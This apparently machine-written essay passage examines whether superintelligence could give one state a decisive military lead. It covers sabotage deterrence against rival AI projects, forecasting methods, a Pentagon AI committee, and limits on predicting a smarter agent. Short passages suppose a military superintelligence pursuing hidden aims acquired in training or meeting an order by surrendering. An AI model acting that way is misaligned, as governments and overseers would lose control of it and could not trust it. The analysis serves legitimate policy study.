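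Governments have also often let a rival finish a dangerous weapon. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the fear of a strike to promote stability. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by spying and secretly tampering with the training of a model, then move on to cyberattacks against data centres or power plants, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The threat of sabotage should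 deter each state from making such a bid.

One clear advantage of the proposal is that the largest data centres are far easier to find and hit than submarines, because they are huge, immobile buildings that use as much electricity as a city. The three authors believe that great powers are already in this position, whether or not they admit it. They recommend making it safer by telling rivals which actions would bring which response, building data centres far from cities, and eventually allowing inspections.

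Unlike nuclear retaliation, which deters because the victim can carry it out after any attack, however successful, sabotage has to come before the project succeeds and may have to work repeatedly. If each act of sabotage has a 90% chance of delaying a project by six months, and a single failure lets the project finish, holding it back for five years would take ten successes in a row, which has only a 35% chance.

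Detection may be harder still. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an "observability problem". Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic with its permission, found much of the evidence about the company's progress ambiguous. A foreign spy agency would normally have less access and more reason to fear the worst. It might also miss an improvement in methods that requires no new construction.

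There is also no obvious moment to act. Unlike a missile launch, which is a distinct event, AI progress comes through a series of models that each look only somewhat more dangerous than the last. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often disagree widely about timing and risk. If they can't agree, two hostile governments are unlikely to choose the same threshold. The government building the AI may think its model is well below the threshold when its rival thinks the model has already passed it.

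Any threshold also gives states a reason to act early. A state that expects sabotage will hide and protect its project, and its rival may then attack before the protection is ready. A cyberattack can spread beyond its target, as NotPetya did. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on American soil, and the president would have to decide whether it was the start of a larger attack.

Supporters can fairly answer that deterrence needn't be certain, since a government might hold back if it thought there was even a one in three chance of losing its most expensive data centres. They can also point out that an unrestrained race carries its own risk of war. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, reports his view that a race for first-mover advantage would increase instability, but also that reducing one of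 his five risks may make another worse. American policy already provides an example, because the guidance that Congress ordered would make AI projects harder to sabotage, which helps protect a lead from theft but weakens the threat on which this kind of deterrence depends.

So far, the proposal identifies a danger but does less to show how to prevent it. A government might plausibly consider sabotage if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but it is much less plausible that governments will recognise that moment reliably enough for the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

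### Four ways to study an event that has never happened

Written scenarios like *AI 2027* are the most vivid method used to study such a lead. Zweibelson (2026) presents another in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps' university press. In his story, China reaches general AI in 2027, partly through theft, and the American government seizes control of OpenAI. On 27 May 2030 the American AI takes over the country's defences. The Chinese AI responds within 12 hours, the two systems destroy each other, and people fall back to seventeenth-century technology without knowing who won.

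Zweibelson's story is useful because its assumptions are specific enough to dispute, unlike a vague warning that AI will transform war. The AIs are forbidden to harm any human being, so they destroy everything people depend on instead. The story also assumes that both are superb at attack and helpless in defence. If they could defend themselves, the American AI might repel the attack, or both might be deterred from attacking.

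Hopkins sketched four main futures for 2040, including a cold war between equal superintelligences. He then wrote a fictional campaign to explore how an adversary might use a superintelligence. Sketching several futures reduces the risk of fixing on one path, but it can't establish how likely each future is.

Expert judgment produces probabilities and dates, but they can be unstable. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers expected machines to be able to do many jobs long before they were used to do them. A year earlier, however, the comparable surveys had put the two dates at 2060 and 2164. Changing the wording of a question can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. These dates are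 of little help in forecasting a decisive lead, because the surveys did not ask which country would have such machines first.

Sarma and colleagues left comparisons between countries out of their review. They disclose that language models drafted most of its text and sometimes invented citations, which the researchers corrected. Their main criticism of the field is that too few of its forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to know which forecasters deserve trust.

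As of November 2025, 59 forecasters on Metaculus, which keeps a public record of forecasts, gave a 6% chance of "yes" on *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). The forecasters chose themselves, so a dozen newcomers with a shared opinion could noticeably change the figure. Nobody can score their answers until five years after general AI arrives, so they have little reason to spend long on the question.

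The question also concerns something other than a decisive advantage. An AI company could become a military power without gaining such an advantage, and a government could gain one while its AI supplier remained an ordinary contractor. The 6% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance that superintelligence gives one side a decisive lead. Separate questions about each premise would be better, such as how far behind the second-best country will be when AI first does most AI research.

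Wargames include an opponent who reacts, which the other methods handle badly. In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of governments and AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 of these games, in which players often reached international agreements and then struggled to make them last. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises that its team ran while working on the scenario.

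A game can show that a plan depends on the enemy doing nothing, or that two players understand the same threat differently. But the organisers have to decide whether a wonder weapon works, so the game can't test that. If their rules give the first superintelligence a devastating cyberattack, the player who gets superintelligence first will usually win, and seeing that result 43 times would be no better evidence that the attack would work in reality than seeing it once.

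Organisers can also discard an unwelcome result. According to a well-known account, when the Japanese navy rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942, an umpire rolled dice and ruled that two of its carriers had been sunk. Admiral Ugaki, who was running the game, overruled him, but the Americans sank four in the real battle.

### Why a detailed scenario is not a probable one

Adding events to a story can't make it more likely, but people often feel that it does. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. One group put the chance at 0.14% on average. Another group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, put it at 0.47%. The less likely outcome seemed more likely because the invasion made the break easier to imagine.

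Zweibelson's date of 27 May 2030 makes his war feel more real in the same way. *AI 2027* tries to prevent this misreading by explaining that 2027 was its most likely single year at publication, but that its median dates were somewhat later.

Critics can make the reverse mistake by multiplying the probabilities of the five premises as if they were independent. The premises tend to be true or false together, because very fast AI progress would help one actor to pull ahead, find a weapon, build it and surprise its rivals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of very fast progress, in which case each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and that each has a 30% chance if progress is slower. Each premise then has a 42% chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives 1.3%. The correct probability that all five are true is 12%, nearly all of it from the fast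 case (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.3⁵).

An unlikely scenario may still be worth preparing for. Sarma and colleagues compare general AI to a crisis over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They advise governments to decide in advance which observations would make them change their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own or doing more than half of AI research. By late 2026, the best models could reportedly complete tasks that take about a week, so governments that follow this advice may have little time to plan.

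### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to do some of this work by enacting *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, part of the annual defence law. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must forecast the development of AI that could lead to general AI, assess what adversaries may do with it, work out how people could override it, and prepare a policy for adopting systems more advanced than any that now exist.

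The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and requires the committee to meet at least every three months. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, with a public version, and its authority ends on 31 December 2027. The law does not define general AI, as Lawfare notes, so the members could end up planning for quite different systems.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so this is only weak evidence of inaction. But the law provides no dedicated staff or money, and the three fear that busy members will pass the work to subordinates who write a report merely to satisfy Congress.

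Senator Jim Banks has tried to make the assignment more concrete. In March he asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans. He also wants the committee to study China's security practices and how someone might sabotage the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). In June a proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have added a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the department.

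Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an official who announces a plan for it may mean the chatbots on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon's AI office has changed its name to match, and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the office to publish more about its work, as it used to. The committee's public report would be more useful if it stated, for each plan, the kind of AI involved, the assumed U.S. lead over rivals, and the time the factories are expected to take.

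## Why a superintelligence's methods of war cannot be predicted, and what still can

When Mitre and Predd warned the Senate about wonder weapons, their main example was a cyberattack, an existing kind of weapon. Two arguments suggest that a lack of imagination isn't the only reason they used a familiar example. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we can't know now what people will only discover later. Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting a smarter agent's every move would require being as capable as that agent. If they are right, nobody can describe a superintelligence's methods of war in detail beforehand. This doesn't mean that nothing can be said about such a war, though people often treat the two claims as the same.

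### Popper on future knowledge

Popper argued against *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course, as Marx predicted the fall of capitalism. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the short version of his argument from 1957. Its premises are that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. It follows that we can't predict the course of history. Popper then concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

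According to McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Thomas Malthus predicted mass starvation from the population trends and farming knowledge of his day, and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. McDonough adds that Marx's own books may have helped make his prediction fail, because capitalists could read them and change their practices. Military forecasts can fail in the same way, since an enemy who reads that its tanks will be obsolete has a reason to change them.

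Popper admitted that his brief case for the second premise was not a logical proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he later offered one, which concluded that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. He meant the proof to cover calculating machines as well as people. If it does, it would also cover a superintelligence, and a government that asked its AI what weapons the AI would invent over the next five years could not get a complete answer, however honest and capable the AI was.

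Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition, because Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now. This doesn't establish that any such knowledge will exist or that it will matter. The objection seems logically right, but it helps a forecaster little. The article itself predicts that unknown discoveries will influence history, and the unforecast developments since the 1990s suggest that they will influence war too.

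The article also mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. Popper's argument allows such partial predictions. An analyst can reasonably predict that somebody will find a better way to detect submarines, even if the analyst can't say how it will work.

### Vinge and Yudkowsky on smarter agents

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) generalized this difficulty, calling the arrival of superhuman intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

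Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, Yudkowsky's more precise version, states that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. You can't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves.

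The argument applies only where people don't already play perfectly. Anyone who learns the basic strategy of noughts and crosses plays it perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better and would rarely surprise them. The argument also rules out predicting *every* move, but not predicting some of them. A novice can still predict Deep Blue's move when only one is legal.

Another premise, that anyone who can predict a move can also make it, is weaker in war. A general who correctly predicts where an enemy will send 5,000 drones matches the enemy planner's judgement, but he can't copy the attack if he has no drones.

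One reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but it would take far too long to be useful. In war, however, a country that stole its enemy's AI could run the copy to see what it would recommend. The prediction would be unreliable unless the copy received the same orders and intelligence reports as the original.

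People may even fail to recognise a winning method when they see it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand bringing cold water from the river, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look useless to anyone who didn't know the physics behind it. Similarly, a spy might photograph a superintelligence's new weapon, and nobody in the spy's government might be able to work out what it was for.

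### Predicting the winner without the moves

A forecaster can still predict who will win. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he can't guess Kasparov's moves any better than those of a lesser grandmaster. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can make the testable prediction that Kasparov will usually win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where he can't predict any of the turns but is confident that they will arrive.

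Chess ratings put a number on this confidence. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, that could mean 99 wins and a loss, or 98 wins and two draws. The ratings give no information about which opening the stronger player will choose.

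The LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that predicting a player's moves is different from predicting whether it will win. Before each of Deep Blue's chess moves, you write down the probability you assign to each move it could make. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

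If you give a total probability of 20% on each turn to moves that look like blunders, RandomBlue will make about eight of them in a 40-move game, and one may be enough to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move that looks like a blunder, you have probably missed the reason for it. You can therefore predict who will win without foreseeing the moves, because you know that Deep Blue is good at chess and is trying to win.

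### Why war gives less confidence in the winner

Arguments for a decisive strategic advantage often extend the reasoning from chess to war: we can predict that a superintelligence would win, but not how. In chess, that prediction depends on conditions that war mostly lacks, such as equal forces at the start.

Chess players can test unequal forces by having the stronger side start without a piece. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), from the team behind Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, estimates that a missing queen is a handicap of about 8 and a missing knight about 3, where a particular missing pawn counts as 1. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that to break even with the program in fast online games, a human would need a rating of 2550 if it gave up its queen and 3200 if it gave up a knight. By the Elo formula, the player rated 2550 would score only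 about 2% if the program gave up a knight instead of its queen. Someone who knew only that the program was far better than people could not tell which result to expect. A superintelligence belonging to a small country with few weapons might be in the position of the program without a queen.

Chess players also see the whole board, and nothing in the game is random. In war, a storm or an ally's change of mind may matter more than either side's planning. Suppose such events decide 30% of wars and are equally likely to favour either side, while the smarter side wins 99% of the rest. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 84%. That is still a large advantage, and a clever planner could increase it by attacking only when luck mattered less, though it may not get to choose when the war starts.

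The rules of war can change too. In autumn 1950, American-led forces had nearly defeated North Korea when China sent in a huge army and drove them back. A chess player never faces a second opponent halfway through a game. Chess players also agree on who has won, whereas Iran was still fighting months after the American military announced it had achieved its objectives. A prediction that the smarter side will win is hard to test if the two sides disagree about what winning means.

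### Whose goals would it pursue?

Yudkowsky can predict the result of Kasparov's game only because he knows Kasparov wants to win. If you don't know whether your friend wants you to catch your flight, you can't use their driving skill to predict where you will end up.

A superintelligence at war might pursue what its government intended. It might instead follow the literal wording of an order to "end the war quickly", which it could do by surrendering. Or it might pursue an aim of its own that nobody noticed during training. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it shares the government's aims and a 95% chance that it achieves whatever it pursues. The probability that the government gets what it wants is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. If a more capable machine achieves its aims 99% of the time, this rises only to 79%. If the machine's aims differ from the government's, the extra capability makes things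 worse for the government.

In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) expects that weapons will eventually have goals of their own. He notes that a cruise missile can't decide to join an antiwar protest, but he thinks later systems might be able to. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) adds that human minds created every existing theory of war, so a superintelligence might form ideas about war that people could not understand. An officer asked to approve its plan would then have little real control over it. Zweibelson gives no example of such an idea, and he couldn't give one if he is right. This makes his claim difficult to test, but it is no reason to think the claim is false.

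An observer could predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people who find a well-designed alien machine and can recognise its pipes and power cables as efficient ways of moving material and energy, even though they have no idea what the machine is for. Almost any aim in a war requires electricity, working computers and information about the enemy. A superintelligence would therefore probably protect its power supply and communications, whoever's side it was on. An analyst who saw it do so would learn that it was planning something, but would learn very little about the plan.

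### Flash wars and the battlefield singularity

Speed can also make a war unpredictable, even if the machines are fairly simple. The Chinese military scholar Chen Hanghui has written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for the human brain and people have to hand most decisions to machines. Unlike Vinge's singularity, it requires only that machines be faster than people, not smarter. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, compares Chen's idea with the American idea of hyperwar and warns that people might lose the ability to control escalation or to end a war when they choose. He thinks this unlikely in the near or medium term.

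A *flash war* would be a sudden escalation between automated systems that neither side intended. Suppose one side's system responds to each attack with one 1.3 times as strong, and the other side's system responds with one 0.8 times as strong. Each round of two responses then multiplies the intensity of the fighting by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. If each response takes one second, five minutes contain 150 rounds, and the fighting becomes about 360 times as intense. If the second system instead responds at 0.75 times the strength, each round multiplies the intensity by 0.975, and after five minutes it has fallen to about 2% of its starting level.

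Neither side could find this out by testing its own software, because the result depends on both sides' settings and each side keeps its setting secret. The example applies best to jamming and cyberattacks. Missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of them, so people would have some time to intervene.

The name comes from the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. American regulators traced the crash partly to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace set by the volume of trading, regardless of price. As other programs rapidly bought and resold the contracts among themselves, volume rose and the selling program sold faster. The regulators counted more than 27,000 contracts traded by high-speed firms within 14 seconds. An automatic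 safeguard then paused the futures market for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Others have since disputed how much the selling program contributed.

The crash shows that interacting programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is less useful for predicting how a war would go. The exchange could stop the market for all the traders, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. No organisation can pause a war for five seconds or undo a missile strike. But armed forces can decide not to connect their weapons to an automatic response, whereas traders have to deal with strangers thousands of times a day. Rival governments could also set up a direct line for reporting accidents, though it would help only if the fighting lasted long enough for somebody to use it.

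### What a forecaster can still say

Physical laws limit every planner, including a superintelligence. A data centre near Washington is about 12,600 km from Taiwan, and a signal travelling over the Earth's surface at the speed of light takes 42 milliseconds to cover that distance. An AI in the data centre would therefore need at least 84 milliseconds to receive a picture from a fighter over Taiwan and send back a command. At 1,200 miles per hour, the fighter moves about 45 metres in that time. The delay would hardly matter for planning a campaign, but in a close dogfight it would favour a machine on board. We can therefore predict that a superintelligence would have to leave the fastest reactions to computers near the fighting, whose size and power supply would limit what they could do.

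Energy, materials and production impose limits of the same kind. A jet needs fuel, a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and artillery needs shells that have to be manufactured. But some of these limits apply only to a particular method. A shortage of shells would not stop a superintelligence that could win without artillery, so a forecaster has to ask whether other methods could achieve the same goal.

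Existing systems set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. A superintelligence could break into AISI's Zero Energy network at least as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra did, since it could run the older model. At that model's median cost of $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. This bound covers only technical capability, because a real network may have people guarding it, and those defenders would also have better AI by then.

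Popper accepted predictions of the form "if X happens, then Y will happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought science could make unconditional long-range predictions only about isolated, repetitive systems such as the solar system. He also warned that a trend is not a law, because it can change when the conditions behind it change. The doubling of AI's time horizon is a trend, so a forecast based on it should state which conditions have to continue.

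A conditional forecast about war can hold however intelligent the defender is. For example, suppose 5,000 drones attack a city that has 1,000 interceptors and no other defence, and each interceptor can destroy at most one drone. If 90% of the interceptors hit their targets with today's guidance software, they stop 900 drones. With perfect software, they would stop 1,000. Under these conditions, at least 4,000 drones get through.

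A superintelligence could avoid this outcome only by changing one of the conditions. It might jam the drones, hack into them, persuade the enemy not to launch them, or build more interceptors in time. Nobody can tell from the forecast which of these it would choose, but the defender can learn that improving the guidance software is close to useless, and the attacker can learn which surprises to look for.

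### Does more intelligence stop helping?

Critics of the case for superintelligence argue that extra intelligence would soon bring diminishing gains in war, and some of them appeal to limits on prediction. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes one critic, Lawrence, who observes that uncertainty accumulates quickly as one looks further ahead, until things become "too misty to compute". The best planner in the world might then see only slightly further ahead than a good one.

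AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* shows that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, because 5⁴ is 625. Some parts of war probably behave like this. A superintelligence may find the direction of a panicking crowd or next month's weather nearly as hard to predict as a competent officer would.

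But winning doesn't always require prediction. A pinball player can use the flippers to correct the ball's path after every few bounces, and a faster player can correct it more often. AI Impacts also notes that someone who can't predict a chaotic system's exact behavior may still be able to predict its statistics. An insurer, for example, can set a profitable price without knowing which houses will burn down next year.

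More importantly, nobody knows where the gains from intelligence run out. In noughts and crosses they run out at the level of a bright child, but in chess they continued well past the human champions, and experts misjudged how far. Before Leela Chess Zero played slow games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, starting each one without a knight, an international master gave the program "very slim chances" of winning even one, but it won one within days. Kaufman later estimated that even Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, would lose a match of fast games with the same advantage.

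The limit probably differs between military tasks, and for some tasks we can calculate it. A C-17 transport aircraft can carry one heavy tank. If 100 C-17s must deliver 300 tanks, and each flight takes a day each way, the last tanks can't arrive in less than about five days. If human planners already manage it in six, a superintelligence using the same aircraft can save at most one day. Nobody can do a similar calculation for deceiving an enemy general or persuading an ally to change sides, because nobody knows how well those tasks could possibly be done.
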